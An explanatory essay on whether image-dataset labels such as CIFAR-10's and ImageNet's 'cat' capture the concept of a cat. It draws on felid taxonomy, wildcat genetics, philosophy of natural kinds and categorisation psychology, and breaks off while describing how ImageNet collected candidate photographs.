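# Human-labelled image categories and the concept they are meant to capture: the case of cat recognition

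## What does it mean for a label to stand in for a concept?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". Engineers collect photographs, have people record which name goes with each one, and adjust the program until its answers match the records, rather than writing out rules for recognising a cat. Then they count how often its answers match the records on photographs they kept back. If they match for 95% of the cat photographs, people tend to report that the program recognises cats 95% of the time.

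A label stands in for a concept when somebody's record that a photograph shows a cat is used in place of the fact that it does. This is mostly harmless, because most photographs labelled "cat" do show cats. But people also photograph lions, cat toys and dark, blurry shapes under the sofa, and in those cases the label may not match what the photograph shows.

The *concept* is the category the program is meant to recognise, in this case cats. A *class* is one of the fixed names that a dataset allows. A *label* is the class recorded for a particular image, and an *annotator* is a person who assigns or checks labels. *Ground truth* is the field's name for the labels used in scoring, whether or not they are correct.

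### Pixels and a recorded word

The dataset CIFAR-10 is a very simple example of a label standing in for a concept. It holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, including "cat". Alex Krizhevsky, who made it with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, describes the file format on the dataset's web page. Each image takes up 3,073 bytes, of which the first is the label, a number from 0 to 9, and the rest give the red, green and blue values of the pixels. A separate text file lists the class names in order, and "cat" is number 3, counting from 0.

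Training uses 50,000 of these images. The program starts with arbitrary values for its internal numbers, called parameters. It computes a score for each of the ten classes from an image's pixel values. The training procedure compares those scores with the label byte and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the recorded class's score. It repeats this for the whole training set many times. The procedure uses only pixel values and label bytes, so it involves neither a cat nor the word "cat". If someone swapped "cat" and "frog" in the text file, training would run exactly as before and produce the same program.

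The other 10,000 images, 1,000 per class, serve as the test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, write the error on a test set of *n* images as

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}[f(x_i) \neq y_i]$$

Here *x* is the pixels of an image, *y* is its label and *f(x)* is the program's answer. The bracket equals 1 when the answer and label differ and 0 when they match. Accuracy is one minus the error, and *top-1 accuracy* is accuracy when the program gets one guess per image.

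Engineers hold the test images back because a program could do well on its training images by memorising them. If the test images are drawn at random from the same source and played no part in building the program, the error on them is a good estimate of the error on an endless supply of similar images. Recht and colleagues define this supply as a distribution over pairs of an image and its label, so even the ideal long-run error is a rate of mismatch with labels. A bigger test set makes the estimate steadier but does not close any gap between the labels and what the images actually show.

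The other relevant dataset is *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), which is built on WordNet, a dictionary database. WordNet groups English synonyms into sets called *synsets*, gives each a short definition, and arranges them from general to specific. A husky, for instance, sits under working dog, which sits under dog, then canine, then carnivore. Deng, Dong and colleagues planned to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 images each, using search engines to find the images and paid workers to check them.

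ImageNet-1k is the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and more than a million images. It has no "cat" class, only narrower ones such as "tabby cat", "tiger cat" and "Persian cat". According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1k's 50,000 validation images remains the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition, and most researchers still compute it with the 2012 labels.

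### From the animal to the label file

"It's a cat" can be a statement about four different things: the animal in front of the camera, whose species doesn't depend on the photograph; what the photograph shows, which may not be enough to identify the animal; what a viewer says on seeing the photograph; and what someone entered in the label file. For a tabby photographed in good light, all four agree, so people seldom distinguish them.

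A mismatch can arise between the animal and its photograph, between the photograph and the word a viewer chooses, or between that word and the label recorded in the file. WordNet has an entry for "two-year-old horse", which Deng and colleagues mention as hard to illustrate by its very definition. A photograph does not show the horse's age. The viewer's word depends on the viewer's knowledge and habits of speech. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, point out that bats look like birds, that an American "robin" may be a British "redbreast", and that people can disagree over whether "bird" applies to a picture of a bird at all. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* shows a CIFAR-10 image labelled "cat" that human checkers corrected to "frog", so a program that answers "frog" is marked wrong under the original label.

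### Three definitions of "cat"

Under the *taxonomic definition*, a cat is a member of a biological group defined by ancestry. This definition applies to the animal rather than to a photograph of it. It is incomplete without a named group, because the species *Felis catus* contains only house cats, while the family Felidae also includes lions, tigers and the small wildcats.

Under the *perceptual definition*, a cat is what looks like a cat to human viewers. This definition is also incomplete until we specify which viewers and what question they are answering. For example, viewers shown a photograph of a lion will answer "What is this?" differently from "Is this a kind of cat?"

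Under the *label-based definition*, a cat is whatever a given labelling procedure marks as "cat". Training and scoring use only this definition of the three, though hardly anyone would say it explains what cats are. Each dataset has its own version of it.

The cat label in CIFAR-10 is unusually easy to inspect. The dataset's images come from a larger collection, Tiny Images, whose makers typed tens of thousands of nouns into search engines and saved the results. Fergus, Bernal and colleagues explain in *Semantic Label Sharing for Learning with Many Categories* that Krizhevsky and Hinton gave annotators the images found with the words WordNet lists beneath each class name, and told them to reject any that did not belong. According to *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), an image had to contain one dominant object, easily identifiable as a member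 of the class.

Recht and colleagues later traced the images back to their search words. For "cat", the most common is "tabby cat", followed by "tabby", "domestic cat" and plain "cat". The list also includes "mouser" and "felis bengalensis", the leopard cat, a wild Asian species that supplies about 1% of the class. A handful of images trace back to "nougat" and "bedspread", which WordNet does not list under cats; those pictures had probably also turned up under a more relevant word. A CIFAR-10 cat is therefore an image that a search engine returned for one of these words and that an annotator found easy to identify as a cat. The resulting category need not match a zoologist's list of cats or the public's idea of one.

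The people who make a dataset may use categories they know are inaccurate. CIFAR-100, a companion to CIFAR-10, sorts its 100 classes into 20 larger groups, and Krizhevsky concedes on the dataset's web page that mushrooms are not really fruit or vegetables and that bears "aren't really carnivores". A zoologist might dispute the point about bears, since they belong to the order Carnivora and the label is accurate if it refers to ancestry rather than diet.

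### Six photographs

The definitions are easiest to compare on particular pictures. The perceptual column below gives what an ordinary English speaker would probably say about each picture at a glance.

| Photograph | Taxonomic | Perceptual | Label-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear house cat | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| A lion | In the cat family, but not a house cat | "Lion", seldom "cat" | "Lion" in ImageNet-1k |
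| A striped South American wildcat | In the cat family, but not a house cat | Cat | "Tiger cat" for some such images in ImageNet-1k |
| A plush cat | Not a cat | "A cat" or "a toy", depending on the viewer | Depends on the dataset's rule for toys |
| A dark blur that was in fact a cat | Cat | No verdict | Usually left out; "cat" if the label comes from a record |
| A dog that looks like a cat | Not a cat | Cat | "Cat" if the annotators took it for one |

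People can disagree about whether a lion is a cat without being mistaken about anything in the photograph. A viewer who says "lion" will usually grant, if pressed, that lions are big cats. The disagreement is about which group the word "cat" should refer to, and dataset makers choose differently from biologists. CIFAR-100 puts the lion under "large carnivores", with the bear and the wolf.

A wildcat such as the oncilla, a small spotted or striped cat of the South American forests, is harder to place than the lion. Like the lion, it is a different species from the house cat, but most viewers would readily group it with the house cat. Volkov and colleagues found that ImageNet's "tiger cat" class contains striped tabbies, oncillas and tigers. A biologist could use the subfamily Felinae to include the oncilla and exclude the lion, but that would still not separate the oncilla from the tabby.

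Everybody can see that the plush cat is a toy, but it is an open question whether the word "cat" covers it. The re-annotation by Volkov and colleagues includes an image in which the "tabby cat" is a depiction rather than an animal. They kept the label and added the tag "rendition", which they use for toys, drawings and sculptures. A dataset maker who wanted only living animals would throw the image out instead.

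The blur and the dog differ from the earlier cases because there is a fact about what the animal is, but the photograph doesn't show it. Annotators who work by eye cannot recover what the blurred cat's owner knows. Only a *record-based label*, taken from a record about the animal rather than from the picture, could get it right. Even then, it is unclear what a program should do with such an image. If it answers "cat", it may be responding to the food bowl in the corner. Volkov and colleagues had a similar problem with objects only a few dozen pixels across, which annotators could identify only from the surrounding scene. They stopped labelling these objects because the result depended on how hard each annotator chose to look.

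The dog leads to the opposite mistake. Viewers confidently mistake it for a cat, and if the annotators do too, they label the image "cat". A program that correctly answers "dog" is then marked wrong because the ground-truth label is "cat".

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before image classifiers existed. They test for qualities, such as intelligence, that they cannot measure directly. They call such a quality a *construct*, and *construct validity* is whether a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies the idea to AI. It quotes the classic 1955 statement by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote that construct validity is at issue whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of a quality that is not "operationally defined".

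The label-based definition of "cat" is an operational definition, one that defines a quantity by the procedure for measuring it. Someone who sincerely adopts it has no validity problem, because the test measures agreement with the labels and that is all they claim. The problem arises when they also say that the program recognises cats, because most people will take "cats" to mean the animals, or at least things that look like them.

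Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, work out what is needed to justify the stronger claim. A benchmark is a fixed dataset with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare programs. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat it as a kind of intelligence test, with the program as test taker and the images as test items. A score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and bolder conclusions need more of them.

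In their scheme, extending a cat recognition result from the test images to fresh images from the same source requires a large enough random sample that the program has not already seen. Extending it to other people's cat datasets requires evidence that performance holds up when the source changes. Extending it to the task of recognising cats requires an argument that the classes describe that task, that the images cover the full range of what the class name means, and that the scoring rule reflects success. Statistics can justify the first step but not the last, because the last depends on which definition of "cat" one had in mind, and no number of test images will reveal that.

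This is also why a benchmark is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what one cares about. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, call benchmarks "only proxies for real-world tasks". They explain that a dataset large enough to be useful is too large to curate carefully, so its makers fall back on automatic image search and crowds of paid workers. One could add that nobody can test a program on photographs its users have not taken yet.

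A proxy can be consistent and still miss part of its target. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, makes the general point that a benchmark may return the same score every time while systematically under-covering what it should measure. For example, CIFAR-10 required the object in each image to be easily identifiable. That rule is sensible for a clean dataset, but if the annotators applied it properly, it removed blurred cats before any program was tested. A perfect score on the remaining images would be no evidence either way about whether a program can recognise cats in the dark.

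Researchers who build benchmarks often leave such questions unexamined. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only about half of the articles discussed whether the benchmark was valid, and that nearly all had at least one weakness. These benchmarks test text rather than images, so the figures do not apply to ImageNet.

Researchers disagree about how much damage this does. *The Benchmark Trap* holds that the lack of evidence for validity makes many benchmarks largely useless or misleading. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard validity as a matter of degree, and when an assumption is weak, they recommend narrowing the conclusion until the evidence supports it. The milder view looks right for cats. The three definitions agree on a clear photograph of a house cat, so a program's score on such photographs is some evidence of how well it recognises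 cats, whichever definition one prefers. The other five pictures are the problem, and how serious it is depends on how many pictures like them a dataset contains and how many its users will meet.

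## Is being a cat a matter of ancestry or of appearance?

The taxonomic definition has to specify a group, and a house cat belongs to several nested ones: the species *Felis catus*, the genus *Felis*, the subfamily Felinae and the family Felidae. Biologists define such groups mainly by descent, and English speakers use "cat" for all four.

### Which group the word picks out

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List of threatened species, works from the list of cats in *A revised taxonomy of the Felidae* (Kitchener, Breitenmoser-Würsten and colleagues, 2017). Most of the paper's panel of 22 specialists agreed on 41 living species in 14 genera. The genus *Felis* contains the house cat and six wild species, all fairly small. The table shows whether five animals belong to each group.

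| Group | House cat | European wildcat | Oncilla | Cheetah | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species *Felis catus* | In | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Genus *Felis* | In | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Subfamily Felinae | In | In | In | In | Out |
| Family Felidae | In | In | In | In | In |

Kitchener and colleagues cite genetic work that dates the split between the small cats (Felinae) and the big cats (Pantherinae), which include the lion, to about 11.5 million years ago. The long, fleshy vocal folds in the larynx of roaring cats are a better marker of the difference than the ligament under the tongue that zoologists once used to explain it. The ligament supposedly let big cats roar but not purr, but some big cats have it and are not known to roar.

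WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its classes, lists "cat" in two synsets, or sets of synonyms. One also contains "true cat", defined as a feline with soft fur and no ability to roar, and covers house cats and wildcats. The other also contains "big cat" and covers lions and tigers. Both fall under "feline". People can therefore cite WordNet whether or not they count a lion as a cat.

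WordNet's two senses nearly match the two subfamilies, but it lists the cheetah as a big cat and the puma as a wildcat, although the cheetah purrs and the puma is one of its closest relatives. Whoever wrote the entries apparently went by size and reputation. Someone who wanted the taxonomic definition to follow ordinary English would have to choose between the dictionary's definition of big cats and the biologist's.

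### A species by ruling

The narrowest group, *Felis catus*, does not have the firmest boundary. Kitchener and colleagues define a species as a group with its own evolutionary lineage and its own diagnostic traits in body and genes, and they generally expect it to have split from other species at least 800,000 years ago. The house cat is far younger than that. De Martino, De Cupere and colleagues report in *The dispersal of domestic cats from North Africa to Europe* that it descends from the African wildcat, *Felis lybica lybica*, and that people tamed it only within the last several thousand years. Their 87 ancient and modern genomes suggest that it did not reach Europe with the first farmers and arrived only about 2,000 years ago. Cats from earlier European and Turkish sites were genetically European wildcats, according to Scimex's *A twist in the tale*.

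Kitchener's panel gave the house cat its own species name, *Felis catus*, because it followed a 2003 ruling by the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature on how to name wild species and their domestic descendants. Other biologists, such as Witzenberger and Hochkirch (2014) in *The Genetic Integrity of the Ex Situ Population of the European Wildcat*, call it *Felis silvestris catus*, which makes it a subspecies of the European wildcat.

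The panel disagreed about the wildcats. One member, Carlos Driscoll, would classify the European, African and Asian wildcats and the Chinese mountain cat as one species. Another, Colin Groves, would make each of them a species and split the African and Asian wildcats into three. The published list falls between these two positions. The specialists examined much the same skins, skulls and DNA, but differed over how separate populations must be to count as different species.

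The list is also about to change. The IUCN Cat Specialist Group's *Classification of living species* notes that the 2017 scheme is under review, and Butler (2026) reports in *A new cat species was just discovered. Several more may follow* that a task force has been at work since 2025 and will introduce all its changes at once. In September 2026 biologists described the tilcayo, a small spotted cat from the cloud forests of Bolivia whose lineage split from its nearest relatives about 1.4 million years ago. The animal had lived for years at a wildlife sanctuary after a local family took it in, as Flores (2026) recounts in *Meet Earth's newest wild cat species*, but nobody had recognised from its appearance that it belonged to an undescribed species.

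Practical interests also affect decisions about which cats count as separate species. Tadeu Gomes de Oliveira, co-chair of the Cat Specialist Group, told Butler's outlet that the number of South American tiger-cat species could rise from three to six or seven. He also wants the munoai, a pampas cat with perhaps 200 animals left, to be classified as its own species because that status attracts conservation money. This reason has nothing to do with ancestry, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

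A new taxonomy can change a photograph's label without anyone looking at the photograph again. iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify pictures of wildlife, split its entry for *Felis silvestris*, citing the 2017 revision. When its software could not assign an old identification to one of the new species, it replaced the identification with the genus name *Felis*.

These disputes all concern boundaries within the cat family. No taxonomist doubts that a tabby, an oncilla and a tilcayo are felids or that a dog is not. The taxonomic definition is therefore very reliable for telling cats from dogs, but much less reliable for a dataset whose classes include "wildcat" and "domestic cat".

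### The wildcat's coat and the wildcat's genes

That second kind of boundary causes the most trouble in Scotland. European wildcats survive there in small numbers and interbreed with house cats, and conservationists who want to protect the wildcats and neuter the house cats need to tell them apart.

One method distinguishes wildcats from house cats by their coats. Andrew Kitchener, who later chaired the 2017 panel, published a scoring scheme with three colleagues in *A diagnosis for the Scottish wildcat* (2005). An examiner scores seven features, including the stripes on the neck and shoulders, the bands and tip of the tail, and the line down the back. Each feature gets 1 point if it looks like a house cat's, 3 if it looks like a wildcat's and 2 if it falls between, so totals run from 7 to 21. Field workers have commonly treated a cat scoring 19 or more as a wildcat.

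The other method uses DNA. *Distinguishing the victim from the threat* reports a test with 35 markers, each a place in the genome where wildcats and house cats tend to differ by a single letter. The researchers ran it on 295 cats from the wild and from captivity, then checked its assumptions on some of them with 3,097 further markers. Cats living wild in Scotland formed an unbroken genetic range from wildcat to house cat, which geneticists call a hybrid swarm. Older wildcat specimens and the captive wildcats clustered at the wildcat end, though even the older specimens had some house-cat ancestry.

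Coat scores matched the genetic results so poorly that the researchers call either score alone an unreliable guide to whether a cat is a hybrid. They attribute the mismatch to long interbreeding. In an unmixed population, the genes for a wildcat's stripes are inherited together with the rest of its genes, but each generation of crossing separates them a little more.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a wildcat mates with a house cat, and the descendants then mate only with pure wildcats for two generations. A kitten in the last litter has one house cat among its eight great-grandparents, and at any given gene it has a 1 in 4 chance of carrying the house-cat version. If three independent genes controlled the coat, the chance that all three came through purely wild would be

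$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^3 \approx 0.42$$

About two in five such kittens would have a perfect wildcat coat, although an eighth of their ancestry is domestic. With 35 independent markers instead of three coat genes, the chance of finding no domestic version falls to about 1 in 24,000. Real markers don't fit this calculation as neatly, but it explains why DNA can reveal a house-cat ancestor that the coat does not show.

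A DNA test still can't settle which cats count as wildcats, because it gives only a position on a scale. The coat score does too, so the number of cats on which the two disagree depends on where someone draws the line on each. The researchers recommend using both tests together and urge Scottish conservationists to define which measures should determine what counts as a wildcat. Better genetics would measure a cat's mixed ancestry more precisely, but people would still have to decide where to draw the line.

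Elsewhere the coat may be a good guide to ancestry. In *Low rates of hybridization between European wildcats and domestic cats* (2018), Steyer, Tiesmeyer and colleagues tested 1,071 wildcats from Germany and Luxembourg and classed only 3.5% as hybrids. In *Spatial capture–recapture with multiple noninvasive marks*, researchers used six coat features to sort pictures from automatic cameras into wildcats and house cats. They note that hybrids may have been placed in either group, since they are hard or impossible to identify by looks, but geneticists had found no sign of recent interbreeding in the area. A striped tail in a photograph is therefore better evidence of a wildcat in some places than in others, but the photograph doesn't show where it was taken.

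Experts can also misidentify a cat when they have a physical specimen to examine. In 1930 a zoologist named a wildcat subspecies from Majorca based on one skull and skin. Groves later measured the skull's brain capacity, and Kitchener and colleagues report that the animal was a house cat.

### Putnam's robot cats

People talked about cats for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes or common descent, so it may seem odd to claim that the word has always meant a line of descent. In a traditional philosophical view, "cat" was shorthand for a description, such as "a small furry animal that purrs and catches mice", and anything that fit the description was a cat.

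Hilary Putnam attacked part of this view in *It Ain't Necessarily So* (1962). He asked readers to imagine discovering that the creatures we keep as pets have always been machines, and that someone on Mars controls their every movement through a tiny radio receiver in the head. "We will still call them 'cats'", he wrote, and he added that they would *be* cats. If he is right, "cats are animals" is a very firm belief that we could in principle find out to be false, rather than a truth by definition like "bachelors are unmarried".

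In the 1970s Putnam developed this into a theory of how such words work. Speakers attach the word "cat" to samples, such as the animals around the house, and it then applies to anything with the same underlying nature, whether or not anyone knows what that nature is. Most speakers leave the details to specialists, which Putnam called the division of linguistic labour. For example, a person can use the word "gold" competently and still need a jeweller to tell gold from pyrite.

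Saul Kripke reached a similar position in *Naming and Necessity*, first given as lectures in 1970. He argued that if scientists found that gold was not really a metal, no newspaper would announce that gold does not exist. Kripke also discussed Putnam's cats, and separated the question of what cats might turn out to be from the question of what could have been a cat. We might discover that the actual cats are demons or machines, in which case cats would turn out not to be animals. But if cats are animals, as they surely are, then little demons that looked and acted just like them in some imagined world would not be cats. On Kripke's view, once we know what cats in fact are, nothing that lacks that nature could be a cat, however closely it resembles one.

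This correctly implies that the dog that looks like a cat isn't one, because it lacks what the sample cats have in common. It also agrees with the taxonomist that looks alone never determine whether something is a cat. But Putnam's story raises a difficulty for anyone who thinks "cat" simply means "member of the family Felidae", because his robots have no feline ancestors and he still calls them cats. A defender can answer that the taxonomic definition is a finding about the animals that people have been calling cats, not a dictionary definition, just as it is a finding that water is H₂O. If the finding were wrong, the taxonomic definition would be abandoned too.

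A harder problem is that the samples do not determine how broad the group is. The tabby on the sofa shares an underlying nature with every other tabby, but also with wildcats, lions and, more distantly, all mammals, so "the same kind of thing as this" fits every row of the table above. John Dupré's *Natural Kinds and Biological Taxa* (1981) makes the related point that everyday names often cut across biological groups. One of its examples is the lily family, which in the classification of the time included onions and garlic. A gardener who refuses to call an onion a lily has neither discovered nor missed a botanical fact, and the same is true of someone who won't call a lion a cat.

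### What people say about robot cats

Putnam and Kripke both relied on what speakers would say, but judged this mainly by their own intuitions. To test speakers' judgments, Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996), in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, gave 28 London undergraduates short stories about a pet cat named Tibby. In one story, scientists discover that all cats, including Tibby, are robots controlled from Mars. In another, a vet finds that Tibby is a robot although other cats are ordinary mammals. In a third, it turns out that no cat can miaow and that parasites in the fur make the noise. The students also read matching stories about tigers, gold, water, bronze, lemons and oaks, and marked statements about each as true or false. A second experiment repeated the test on 37 students with the stories in random order.

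Two of the statements were directly about category membership. In the robot stories, they were "Tibby is a cat, though we were wrong about her being a mammal" and "Tibby is not a cat, though she is a robot controlled from Mars". The percentages below pool all seven kinds of thing, which did not differ reliably once the order was random. Each cell gives the result from the first experiment, then the second.

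| Discovery | Judged "is a cat" true | Judged "is not a cat" true |
|---|---|---|
| Every cat is a robot | 87%, 90% | 38%, 23% |
| Only Tibby is a robot | 49%, 51% | 76%, 64% |
| No cat can miaow | 91%, 94% | 8%, 7% |

Most students answered as Putnam did on his own case, but the second column and the second row are a problem for the theory. If a robot is a cat when all cats are robots, nobody should also agree that Tibby is *not* a cat, yet a fair number did. If every other cat is a mammal, a single robot should not count as a cat, but about half the answers accepted it as one.

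Braisby and colleagues also counted how often a student gave the same answer, true or false, to both of these statements. In the first experiment, this happened in 31% of cases when every cat was a robot and 34% when only Tibby was. In the second, the figures were 15% and 20%. The students were not knowingly playing with words, since 27 of the 37 in the second experiment thought it inconsistent to answer that way, yet did so about as often as the others.

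Braisby and colleagues conclude that "cat" has more than one sense, even for one speaker in one sitting. In one sense it refers to the particular creatures we have always called cats, whatever they are made of. In another it refers to things with the properties we thought cats had, so if those creatures all turned out to be robots, there would be no cats. The philosopher John Canfield argued much the same about tigers in 1983. If we made such a discovery about tigers, he argued, we could reasonably say either that tigers are robots or that there never were any tigers.

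The wording of the statements may account for some of this. Each joins two claims, and a student who was sure Tibby was a robot might mark "Tibby is not a cat, though she is a robot" as true mostly for its second half. The plainer statement "Cats do exist" got far steadier answers, and in the first experiment 92% called it true even when every cat was a robot. Braisby and colleagues discount this result because a student could mean only that those creatures exist. The study probably still overstates how often people contradict themselves, though it would take a lot of misreading to explain why half of the students accepted a lone robot as a cat.

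Kripke's followers instead reply that surveys are irrelevant, because whether cats have an essence is a question about cats, and students can be wrong about it. Braisby and colleagues accept this. They object that Kripke and Putnam had supported the view that cats have an essence by appealing to what everybody would say, when not everybody says it.

Later research has moved towards the idea that words for natural kinds have two senses. Tobia and co-workers (2017) start from another of Putnam's stories, about a liquid that looks, tastes and quenches thirst exactly like water but has a different chemical make-up. Philosophers usually say that it isn't water. Tobia argues that people apply two sets of criteria to natural kinds, so the same person may give different answers when asked whether the liquid is "really" water. If that also holds for "cat", some of the conflict between ancestry and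 appearance is within each speaker.

### Animals that change their looks

Psychologists had already tested this question with less exotic stories. They kept an animal's origins the same, changed how it looked, and asked what it was.

For *Constancy of Generic Identity in the Years Three to Six* (1969), Rheta DeVries let young children pet a tame cat named Maynard. She then hid his front half behind a screen, leaving his tail end in view, and fitted him with a lifelike dog mask. Many of the three-year-olds said he was now a dog, while most six-year-olds said he was a cat in a mask.

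In the 1980s, Frank Keil told children a story in which doctors dye a raccoon black, bleach a white stripe down its back and sew in a sac of foul-smelling liquid, until it looks and smells exactly like a skunk. Children of about five tended to say it had become a skunk, while children of nine or ten mostly said it was still a raccoon. Children of every age agreed that a coffee pot remade as a bird feeder was now a bird feeder, so the older children were not just reluctant to let things change. In a companion task, Keil described an animal that looked like a horse but was found to have a cow's insides, cow parents and cow young. The older children again went by the insides and the parents.

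In *Similarity, Typicality, and Categorization* (1989), Lance Rips had adults read about a creature called a sorp, which had feathers and wings and ate seeds. Chemical waste altered it until it had a brittle shell, six legs and the general look of an insect, but it later mated with an ordinary sorp and had ordinary sorp young. Using 10-point scales from bird to insect, readers judged the altered creature more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. In another story, a bird-like creature matured into an insect-like one, and readers judged its early form more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect. Rips concluded that people judge whether something looks like a member of a category separately from whether it is one.

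*Metamorphosis*, by Hampton, Estes and Simmons, used stories of this type again and had readers rate each creature before and after its change. The first experiment reproduced the gap Rips had found between how typical an animal seems and what people say it is. Braisby and colleagues had been less convinced. In their stories about a single robot, fewer than half of the answer patterns matched what a believer in essences should say (46% in the first experiment, 47% in the second). They point out that Rips and Keil let people give only one answer per story. In another of Keil's stories, for example, a horse is painted with stripes, and a person who thinks it is a horse in one way and a zebra in another can record only one of those views.

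Keil's and Rips's results are still hard to reconcile with a definition based only on appearance. From about the age of nine, people give weight to facts that a photograph can't show, such as who an animal's parents were. So an annotator who labels a picture "cat" is probably using the animal's appearance as evidence that it is a cat, not just saying that it looks like one.

### Cats as a family of resemblances

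People apply the word "cat" quickly and with little disagreement, though hardly any of them could define a felid. To explain this kind of ability, Eleanor Rosch proposed in the 1970s that everyday categories have a centre in most people's minds rather than a sharp definition. This centre is the category's *prototype*, a summary of the features that its members tend to share. When Rosch asked students to rate how good an example each item was of its category, their answers were very consistent, with robins near the top for "bird" and penguins near the bottom.

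James Hampton, one of the three authors of the robot-cat study, gives the theory a simple form. Each feature *i* has a weight, and an object *x* counts as a member if its weighted features add up to enough:

$$S(x) = \sum_i w_i\, f_i(x) \ge t$$

Here *f* is the degree to which the object has the feature, *w* is how much that feature matters, and *t* is the threshold. No single feature is required, so a hairless cat loses the points for fur but still passes the threshold on its other features. An animal close to the threshold is a borderline case, and people may classify it differently because their thresholds differ or because one person's threshold shifts with the question.

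Rosch also explained why people say "cat" and not "animal" or "Persian". In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), Rosch and four colleagues asked people to list the features of things at different levels of generality. People could list very few common features for broad categories such as furniture, many for chairs, and only a few more for narrower categories such as kitchen chairs. The middle level, called the *basic level*, is also the most general one at which objects share a recognisable outline. Psychologists usually put "cat" and "dog" at this level.

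Pierre Jolicoeur, Mark Gluck and Stephen Kosslyn showed in *Pictures and Names* (1984) that people name unusual members of a category by their narrower name. For example, people say "penguin" sooner than "bird" when shown a penguin. A lion is also an unusual cat, which would explain why viewers say "lion" first and still agree that it is a kind of cat. Two annotators with the same concept of a cat could therefore label a lion differently if the question were worded differently for each.

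The formula can include hidden features as well as visible ones. "Had cat parents" could be one of the features, with a large weight. A person who gave it nearly all the weight would be using something close to the taxonomic definition, while a person who gave it none would be going by looks alone. Most of the students in the Tibby experiments seem to fall somewhere between. Because the weights can vary, prototype theory can't be used to decide whether a robot is a cat until they are specified.

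### What infants count as a cat

Very young infants come closest to judging by appearance alone, because they know nothing of species and cannot follow a story about surgery. Paul Quinn, Peter Eimas and Stacey Rosenkrantz studied three- and four-month-olds in *Evidence for Representations of Perceptually Similar Natural Categories* (1993), using the fact that infants look longer at what is new to them. Each infant saw colour photographs of different cats, two at a time, and then a new cat next to a dog. If the infant had formed a category that included cats but excluded dogs, it should look longer at the dog.

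Infants who had seen a series of cats looked longer at a dog than at a new cat, so their category of cats excluded dogs. But infants who had seen a series of dogs showed no such preference for a cat over a new dog, so their category of dogs included cats. Both categories excluded birds.

The explanation is that dogs vary more in shape than cats, from flat-faced to long-snouted and from squat to leggy. Suppose the cats' snouts were 2 to 4 units long and the dogs' were 1 to 10. Most dogs would then fall outside the range an infant had seen in a series of cats, while every cat would fall within the range seen in a series of dogs. Quinn and colleagues tested this idea with a set of dogs that varied no more than the cats did, and the infants' category of dogs then excluded cats too.

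Robert French, Denis Mareschal and colleagues used a computer model to make the explanation exact. They measured ten features of the animals in the photographs, such as leg length and the distance between the ears, and found that the cats' values mostly lay within the spread of the dogs' values. They then trained small neural networks to reproduce these ten values. Such a network reproduces familiar kinds of input more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so its error can stand for an infant's looking time. As with the infants' looking times, a network trained on cats had large errors on dogs, while one trained on dogs had small errors on cats.

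Their later paper, *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization* (2004), reports a more telling test, which used photographs selected and altered so that the cats became the varied group and the dogs the uniform one. The model predicted that the lopsidedness would reverse, and in infants it did. The lopsidedness disappeared with pictures in which neither group's features fell inside the other's.

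What looks like a cat to an infant depends on which cats and dogs it has seen. An adult has seen thousands of both, heard their names and learned a few facts about them, so a few dozen pictures in an experiment would hardly change how an adult separates the two. But the perceptual definition already had to specify a viewer, and these studies show that it must also specify what that viewer has seen before.

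### The dog and the blur

Two of the six photographs described earlier are a problem for defining cats by their looks. The first shows a dog that everybody takes for a cat. If a cat is whatever looks like a cat to human viewers, this animal is a cat and its owner is wrong to call it a dog. Almost nobody would accept that, not even the viewers once they had met the dog. People accept that their impression of an animal can be wrong, which would make no sense if that impression determined whether it was a cat.

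A defender of the appearance-based definition can say that a cat is whatever would look like a cat to an attentive person who could watch it move, in good light and from several angles. This gets most dogs and cats right. It also covers the dark blur under the sofa, which would look like a cat if someone switched on the lamp. But this definition, like the taxonomic one, applies to the animal rather than the photograph, and an annotator who has only the photograph can't view the animal under those conditions.

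The taxonomic definition classifies both animals correctly but is no more help to the annotator. If someone has a record of the animal, they can use the definition to show that a label is wrong. Otherwise, people have to judge by appearance, which is very safe for a clear photograph of a tabby.

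## How does a photograph come to be labelled "cat"?

Few datasets include records of the animals photographed, so most annotators have only a picture and a word that somebody else has already attached to it. They decide whether the two match. Deng and colleagues built ImageNet, the largest hand-checked image collection of its time, this way, and described the procedure in 2009 using "cat" and "Burmese cat" as examples.

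### Finding candidate photographs

The team started with a synset and typed its synonyms into several image search engines, which an ImageNet poster from 2009 lists as Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. The engines typically returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the team varied the queries to get more. When a word from the parent synset also appeared in the synset's definition, they added it to the query. For example, WordNet's definition of a whippet mentions dogs and greyhounds, so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had an average of more than 10,000 candidate pictures per synset.

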